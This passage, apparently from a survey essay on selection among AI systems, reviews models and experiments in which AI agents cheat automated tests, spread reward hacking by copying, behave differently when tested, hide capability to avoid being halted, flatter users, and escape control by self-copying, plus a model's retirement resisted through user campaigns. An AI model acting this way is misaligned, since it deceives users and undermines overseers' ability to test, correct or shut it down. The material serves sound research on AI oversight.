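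Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment, which would remove the reward for misleading human judges. But the Darwin Gödel Machine agent with the perfect honesty score had cheated an automated test, and Harris accepts that such cheating would continue.

Severe penalties can also favour AI systems that only pretend to help people. Lo and Zhao compare such systems with others that really help, openly serve themselves, or escape human control by copying themselves. In their example, helping reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, pretending by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent, and evaluators misjudge one system in ten. Helpful systems then grow fastest only if the penalty for appearing self-serving is between about 12 and 56 per cent of growth. Openly self-serving systems outgrow them if the penalty is smaller, and pretenders do if it is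 larger, because helpful systems lose so much growth when evaluators misjudge them. Reducing errors would therefore do more good than increasing already severe penalties.

In both models, deception can spread even if no AI system intends to deceive. It would spread sooner with faster generations, but whether it spreads at all depends on the standard people use to allocate computing power.

### Competition for views and beliefs

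Displacement can also mean that people lose influence over what others see and believe. *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (Bossens, Feng and Ong, 2024) simulates this on a platform loosely modelled on YouTube. It is one of the few studies to vary the speed of evolution separately from AI's other advantages.

The model had 30 agents, 10 representing AI systems and 20 representing people. Each held one of ten beliefs, numbered from 0 to 9, and broadcast messages about them. Each agent used a small neural network to choose its messages. At every step, an agent saw four messages, which were more likely to come from influential agents or agents with similar beliefs. After 50 steps, an evolutionary algorithm changed the networks, favouring those whose messages had attracted more views. Agents lost some fitness if their messages contradicted their own beliefs.

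With equal abilities, the AI agents received about a third of the views, in line with their numbers. Bossens and colleagues then let the AI agents post more often, evolve faster, start with more influence over recommendations and hold fixed beliefs. With all these advantages, they received up to 84 per cent of the views. Recommendation influence and frequent posting had the largest effects, and faster evolution had a smaller one. The AI share ranged from 60 per cent when the platform gave influence the least weight in its recommendations to 95 per cent when it gave influence the most.

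Speed mattered even less for persuasion. When AI agents had no advantages, 5 per cent of the human agents held belief 0, an extreme position. That share rose to 49 per cent when AI agents had every advantage and all promoted belief 0, and to 48 per cent when their only advantage was that they never moved from belief 0. Almost the entire effect came from AI agents keeping their belief fixed, which is the opposite of fast adaptation.

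The share rose to 85 per cent when human agents could learn from only a few fixed sources. In a larger simulation with 100 AI and 200 human agents, AI received a similar share of views, but the human agents' beliefs were spread much more evenly because they had more sources to learn from. Platforms can influence these conditions by limiting how often an account posts and recommending a wider range of channels.

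Because each agent sees a fixed number of messages, AI can gain views only by taking them from people. Real audiences can spend more time online, up to a limit. The human agents also learn by a simple rule, and Bossens and colleagues do not claim that real users learn this way. Their percentages are therefore poor predictions, but their comparison of AI's advantages is useful. A rapidly improving AI system may gain less from its improvement than a mediocre one gains from controlling the recommendation algorithm.

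### Governance as a brake

Governance is central to the model in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026). The model is a network of people and AI agents, each with a physical condition (its access to resources), a psychological condition (the trust it inspires) and a social condition (its legitimacy). AI agents also have a level of development. People and AI gain more from each other when each supplies what the other needs. Governance restrains the AI agents' development and discourages changes that would be hard to reverse.

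A version with only one variable shows how the equations behave:

rate of change of *x* = *b* − *ax* − *x*³

Let *x* be AI's level of development, *b* the outside support for it, and *a* the strength of governance and other restraints minus the strength of the mutual benefits. If *a* is positive, the system has only one resting point, which it reaches from any start. With *b* at 1, raising *a* from 1 to 10 lowers that resting point from 0.68 to 0.10, so very strict governance keeps the system stable but suppresses development. If the restraints are weaker than the mutual benefits that reinforce growth, *a* is negative and there can be two stable resting points. With *b* at 0.1 and *a* at −1, they are at about 1.05 and −0.95. The system's starting position then determines which one it reaches, and a temporary shock can push it permanently into the worse one.

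Chakraborty reports the same pattern in simulations of the full network. Moderate governance produced high scores for coexistence and almost no domination by either side. Too little or too much governance led to domination, to suppressed development, or to a lasting state in which neither side benefited much.

This is weak evidence that governance works, because the equations build in much of the answer. In the model, the whole society moves in whichever direction raises a combined score for safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and development, minus a penalty for conflict. Real companies and governments often pursue goals that lower such a score. Governance in the model also never fails, arrives late or serves the interests of those it is supposed to restrain. The model is more useful for explaining why small changes in restraint can sometimes have large and lasting effects.

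### Bargaining, law and planning

People and AI systems might also negotiate, which neither Lo and Zhao nor Harris allows. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models a bargain over resources between people and an AI that can pursue its own goals, to find out whether people end up at least as well off as before AI.

An AI that does not care about people will give them resources only in return for what they add to its output. If it could produce 70 per cent as much without them, it will give up at most 30 per cent of the resources. People may need less than before to live equally well, because AI makes resources more productive. In the model, if AI makes resources five times as productive, people need a fifth of them to live as well as before. Trade can then keep people as well off only while the AI's independence, the share of its output that it could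 produce without them, is below 80 per cent.

The AI's capability does not appear in this condition because greater capability increases what the AI gains from cooperation and what it can get alone by the same factor. As in Lo and Zhao's model, the outcome depends on how well AI can do without people. Mohseni expects this independence to rise with capability, but assumes it rather than proving it.

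Even while people are useful, bargaining guarantees them only what they would have if negotiations failed. If AI could outbid them for land and energy, that could be less than they had before AI. Their position is also weak if AI can buy the same labour from many competing groups, because the groups will undercut each other even if AI could not function without human labour. A coalition or government that controls something essential, such as chips, can demand more, but it may not share the proceeds with everyone else.

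Laws can help by penalizing AI for mistreating people. But once the AI in the example is fully independent, the penalty that people can impose must exceed a fifth of everything it can produce. A fine that is severe today may be trivial after ten years of growth. Mohseni adds that if AI systems enforce the law, people still depend on those systems to care about them.

Enforcement also has to keep pace with new variants. Suppose that a cooperative AI leaves people 20 per cent of its resources, while a greedy one keeps everything. If monitors catch half the greedy systems and remove 30 per cent of their resources, a greedy system loses 15 per cent on average, so it grows faster than the cooperative one. If monitors catch 80 per cent, the average loss is 24 per cent and the greedy system grows more slowly. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, greedy systems weaken enforcement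 as they spread. In this example they take over once they exceed about 17 per cent of the population, which is a good reason to keep monitors separate from the systems they watch.

An important objection to the more pessimistic conclusions is that an AI with limited goals might get all it wanted without taking anything from people. Trade would end, but people would be no worse off than before. Mohseni accepts this, and the claim that AI must care almost perfectly about people holds only if the AI keeps wanting more resources.

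The problem also changes if AI and people can plan. An AI might help people only until its own backups were ready, and people could refuse to build the factories or power supplies that would make AI independent.

But if people announce that they will halt development of any system above a certain level of capability, every system that aims to continue has a reason to hide its capability, including systems that don't aim to harm people. Mohseni shows that when hiding takes little effort and is hard to detect, all the highly capable systems do it, and people can no longer use tests to decide when to stop.

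## Experiments and observations of selection among AI systems

In the mathematical models, the traits that spread among AI systems depend on what people reward, and only observation can show what people reward in practice. Researchers have bred computer programs for decades, and companies now choose between versions of AI systems several times a year, so there is some evidence about which traits this selection favours.

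### Programs that exploited their scoring

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who evolve computer programs. Some researchers breed from the programs that score highest on a test they have written. Others set no test and let programs compete, as in Tierra. The first method is a small-scale version of the breeder scenario, and the second is a small-scale version of the ecosystem scenario.

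Breeding software often produced programs that scored well but were useless. GenProg, a system for repairing faulty software, breeds from the variants that pass the most tests. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted. In another experiment, one variant deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring program gave perfect scores to it and the competing variants. In both cases, people had set the test, and offspring inherited code, including code that exploited the test.

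Charles Ofria tried to stop mutations from making a population of self-copying programs copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and selection had favoured programs that stopped copying when they received those inputs.

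Ofria then made the test inputs as random as the normal ones. Programs soon appeared that only sometimes did the tasks that sped up their copying, and a program that did them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He solved the problem by tracking each lineage's copying rate and removing fast copiers as they appeared.

Selection produced variants of Ofria's programs that behaved differently when they were being tested, even though the programs had no motives to hide. But Lehman and colleagues chose their stories because they were surprising, so the collection does not show how often this happens.

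### Agents that rewrite their own code

In older experiments most variation was random. Language models can now propose changes that are likely to work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the software around it, and repeated these steps 80 times:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
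2. Have the parent read the records of its own test results, propose an improvement and make it in a copy of its code.
3. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. It did better because of its inherited code, which had better editing tools and made several attempts at each problem. With a different language model, the evolved code solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks and the original code 19 per cent. Progress soon slowed when the original agent made all the changes.

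*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor called AIDE², which selects agents for skill at AI research. The agents see one set of scores while they work, but AIDE² keeps or rejects them based on their results on hidden data. Every agent gets the same budget, so none can win by using more resources. In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. On four further benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat one that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

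This is evidence that selection for usefulness favours systems that can take over economic roles, including the role of designing AI agents. But the engineers' own agent proposed the rewrites, so the engineers' two years of work also contributed to the result. Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether an evolved agent was better than the engineers' agent at improving other agents. After three runs each, the evolved agent had reached an average score of 0.780 and the engineers' agent 0.782. Three runs each are too few to rule out an advantage, but the scores give no sign that improvement was self-reinforcing.

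Selection also reduced cheating, although the researchers had not selected for honesty. They asked the agents to speed up code and counted how often the gain disappeared when the code ran inside a real program. This happened in 55 per cent of 38 cases with the first agent and 32 per cent with the last. By contrast, a Darwin Gödel Machine agent cheated on its honesty test. The hidden scores may explain the difference, because a trick that works only on visible data does not raise a hidden score.

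One change in the final agent fixed a scoring script that crashed whenever a test failed. The fix was useful, but an agent that can fix part of its own evaluation might also be able to change it in its own favour.

Other successors change different parts of the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the success of an agent's descendants to guide selection. A similar quantity determines long-run success in Harris's model. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that another system, Hyperagents, can edit its own procedure for modifying itself. People then design less of the process, though they can still set the standard for keeping a change.

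### Programs that fight each other

In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues at MIT and the company Sakana AI studied selection through combat. They used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share one memory and try to make each other crash. A warrior earns points for every moment it keeps running, and more as its opponents drop out. Each round produces a new warrior that has to beat the winners of earlier rounds.

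On average, a warrior that evolved against a single human-written opponent could beat or tie with only 28 per cent of human-written warriors. Warriors became more versatile over successive rounds, and one of them beat 80 per cent. Across 96 runs with different starting programs, warriors also came to behave more alike, though their code stayed just as varied. The trend was weak, but it is a reason to doubt Boudry's expectation that many independent breeders will always produce varied AI, since lineages that face similar opponents may arrive at similar behaviour.

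The experiment provides little evidence about whether ordinary commercial selection favours aggression, because the researchers made survival in combat the goal. Also, unlike people defending their computers, the earlier warriors could not change in response to new ones.

| System | What researchers rewarded | What offspring inherited | What researchers kept fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scores on programming tests | The agent's code, tools and instructions | Language model, rule for choosing parents |
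| AIDE² | Hidden scores on AI research tasks | The agent's code, tools and instructions | Language models, budgets, selection rule |
| Digital Red Queen | Outlasting earlier warriors | The warrior's code | Language model, rules of the game |

None of these lineages could improve the language model it relied on. Only the model's developer could do that, so people still controlled much of how fast the lineages adapted.

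### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up a behaviour from one another without any change to their code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid recorded the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to get past the test. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test.

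Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' earlier work, where an automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. The record was empty in the first round, but 33 per cent cheated, largely because they had been told in the team instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

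Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected nearly all of them, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, and 82 per cent if it was already marked as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheat in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. The problem the agents were working on may explain part of this gap, since none of the 3,055 agents given one of the two problems cheated. But the experiments that changed only the record show that seeing a cheat causes more cheating.

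The cheating spread by copying within a group rather than by one lineage outbreeding another. The cheating methods came close to meeting Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, because they varied, agents copied them, and accepted methods spread more than rejected ones. The agents did not meet these conditions, because their weights never changed and cheating did not lead anyone to make more copies of the agents that did it.

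The habit of cheating also faded quickly outside the original conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent.

For natural selection to occur among the agents, cheating would have to affect which agents people copy or which of the agents' work people use to train the next model. Either could easily happen in a company that keeps whatever passes its automatic checks. Vaid leaves open whether training a model on accepted work that involved cheating would have lasting effects.

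Developers may be able to select against this trait. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This result supports the domestication reply. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task. Tests of one agent at a time would also miss most of the cheating in Vaid's teams.

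### A flattering update

In commercial AI, developers decide which versions reach the public, and users influence those decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company chose between versions of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The company ran automated tests of each candidate's ability and safety, and expert testers talked with it. The company then gave promising versions to a small number of users and compared how those users rated and used them.

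In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. User preference had favoured this behaviour in both training and testing. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the users who tried the finished version liked it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery, and the company released the update because users had liked it.

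Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a republished New York Times report, adds that users were more likely to return daily to the flattering version. The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of ChatGPT's success. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published a few months later, OpenAI denies that it judges success by time spent, but it treats regular return as a sign that the product is useful. People may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them, and return rates alone do not show whether the reason is flattery or usefulness.

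OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, four days after the release started, and took about a day to finish. It also promised to test for flattery and to block future releases over such faults even if user trials went well.

Unlike airline passengers, who avoid dangerous airlines, many chatbot users liked the fault, so competition for customers alone might not have removed it. The company corrected the fault by overruling the measure it had relied on. It could do this quickly because it controlled the computers that ran GPT-4o.

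### Protests over a model's retirement

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for most ChatGPT users. Many protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 of their posts. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why some users objected but not how common their views were. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified about 57,000 posts and found that nearly 10 per cent concerned users' rights and the governance of AI.

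The reprieve lasted six months. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure somewhat understates the model's appeal, since newer models had become the default. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust", but OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

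OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but it says that users' protests directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 was itself retired from ChatGPT in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. User preference therefore selected for a trait, GPT-4o's manner, which OpenAI passed on to later models while retiring earlier ones.

GPT-4o's retirement was postponed because its users campaigned for it, although Heylighen says language models have no drive for self-preservation. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement. If this happened on a larger scale, people could lose some control over AI without any system seeking power, because the owner of a popular model would lose too many customers by switching it off.

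*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users also tried to keep GPT-4o for themselves. They could imitate its style or reach it through OpenAI's service for software developers, but they could not copy it because OpenAI had not published its weights. If the weights had been public, attached users could have kept the model running for as long as they liked.

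### Which scenario the evidence supports

So far the evidence fits the breeder scenario. In the experiments with AI agents, people chose the standard of success, supplied the computing power and could stop the process. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that users preferred and retired another despite protests. But much of the evidence about GPT-4o comes from OpenAI, and the experiments could not have shown a shift to open competition, because Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, and Core War programs cannot run outside the game's simulated computer.

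People controlled the breeding of AI systems but did not always get the traits they wanted. Selection favoured useful work, which contributes to people losing economic roles. It also sometimes favoured flattery and cheating on tests, which make AI systems harder to control. None of these studies found selection for traits that would reduce human numbers or cause human extinction.

A shift to open competition could happen one step at a time. Lo and Zhao point out that a system may come to decide how it searches for improvements, how much it experiments and how it passes on the results. People could look for changes such as these:

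| What to observe | Breeder scenario | Open competition |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | People pay for it and can cut it off | Systems buy or take their own |
| New variants | Developers or their tools make them, and keep records | They arise in copies that nobody supervises |
| Standard of success | People set it, and agents cannot change it | Agents change it, or no standard exists beyond spreading |
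| Habits copied between agents | They fade when a fresh agent takes over | They persist across tasks and model versions |
| Withdrawal of a system | It works within days | Copies survive or return |

No single change would be enough to show that AI systems had escaped human control. An agent that pays for its own server but stops when its owner tells it to is still under the owner's control. Unauthorised copies made by a criminal would be outside the developer's control but might still depend on the criminal. The clearest sign would be a population of copies that varied, passed on their differences and kept multiplying while people tried to remove them.

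Growth of this kind could provide one of the measurable thresholds that Rana and Singh want. The formula for new infections per host also works for unauthorised copies. If a copy makes a new one every ten days and lasts eight days, it produces 0.8 new copies on average, so 1,000 copies shrink to about 107 after ten generations. If it lasts 12 days, it produces 1.2, and 1,000 copies grow to about 6,200.

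Adaptation speed matters because the copying rate and the survival time would both change as the copies and the defenders adapted. Investigators would need to estimate both from the copies they found, and would tend to miss the best-hidden ones. A falling count could therefore mean that removal was working or that the remaining copies had become harder to detect.
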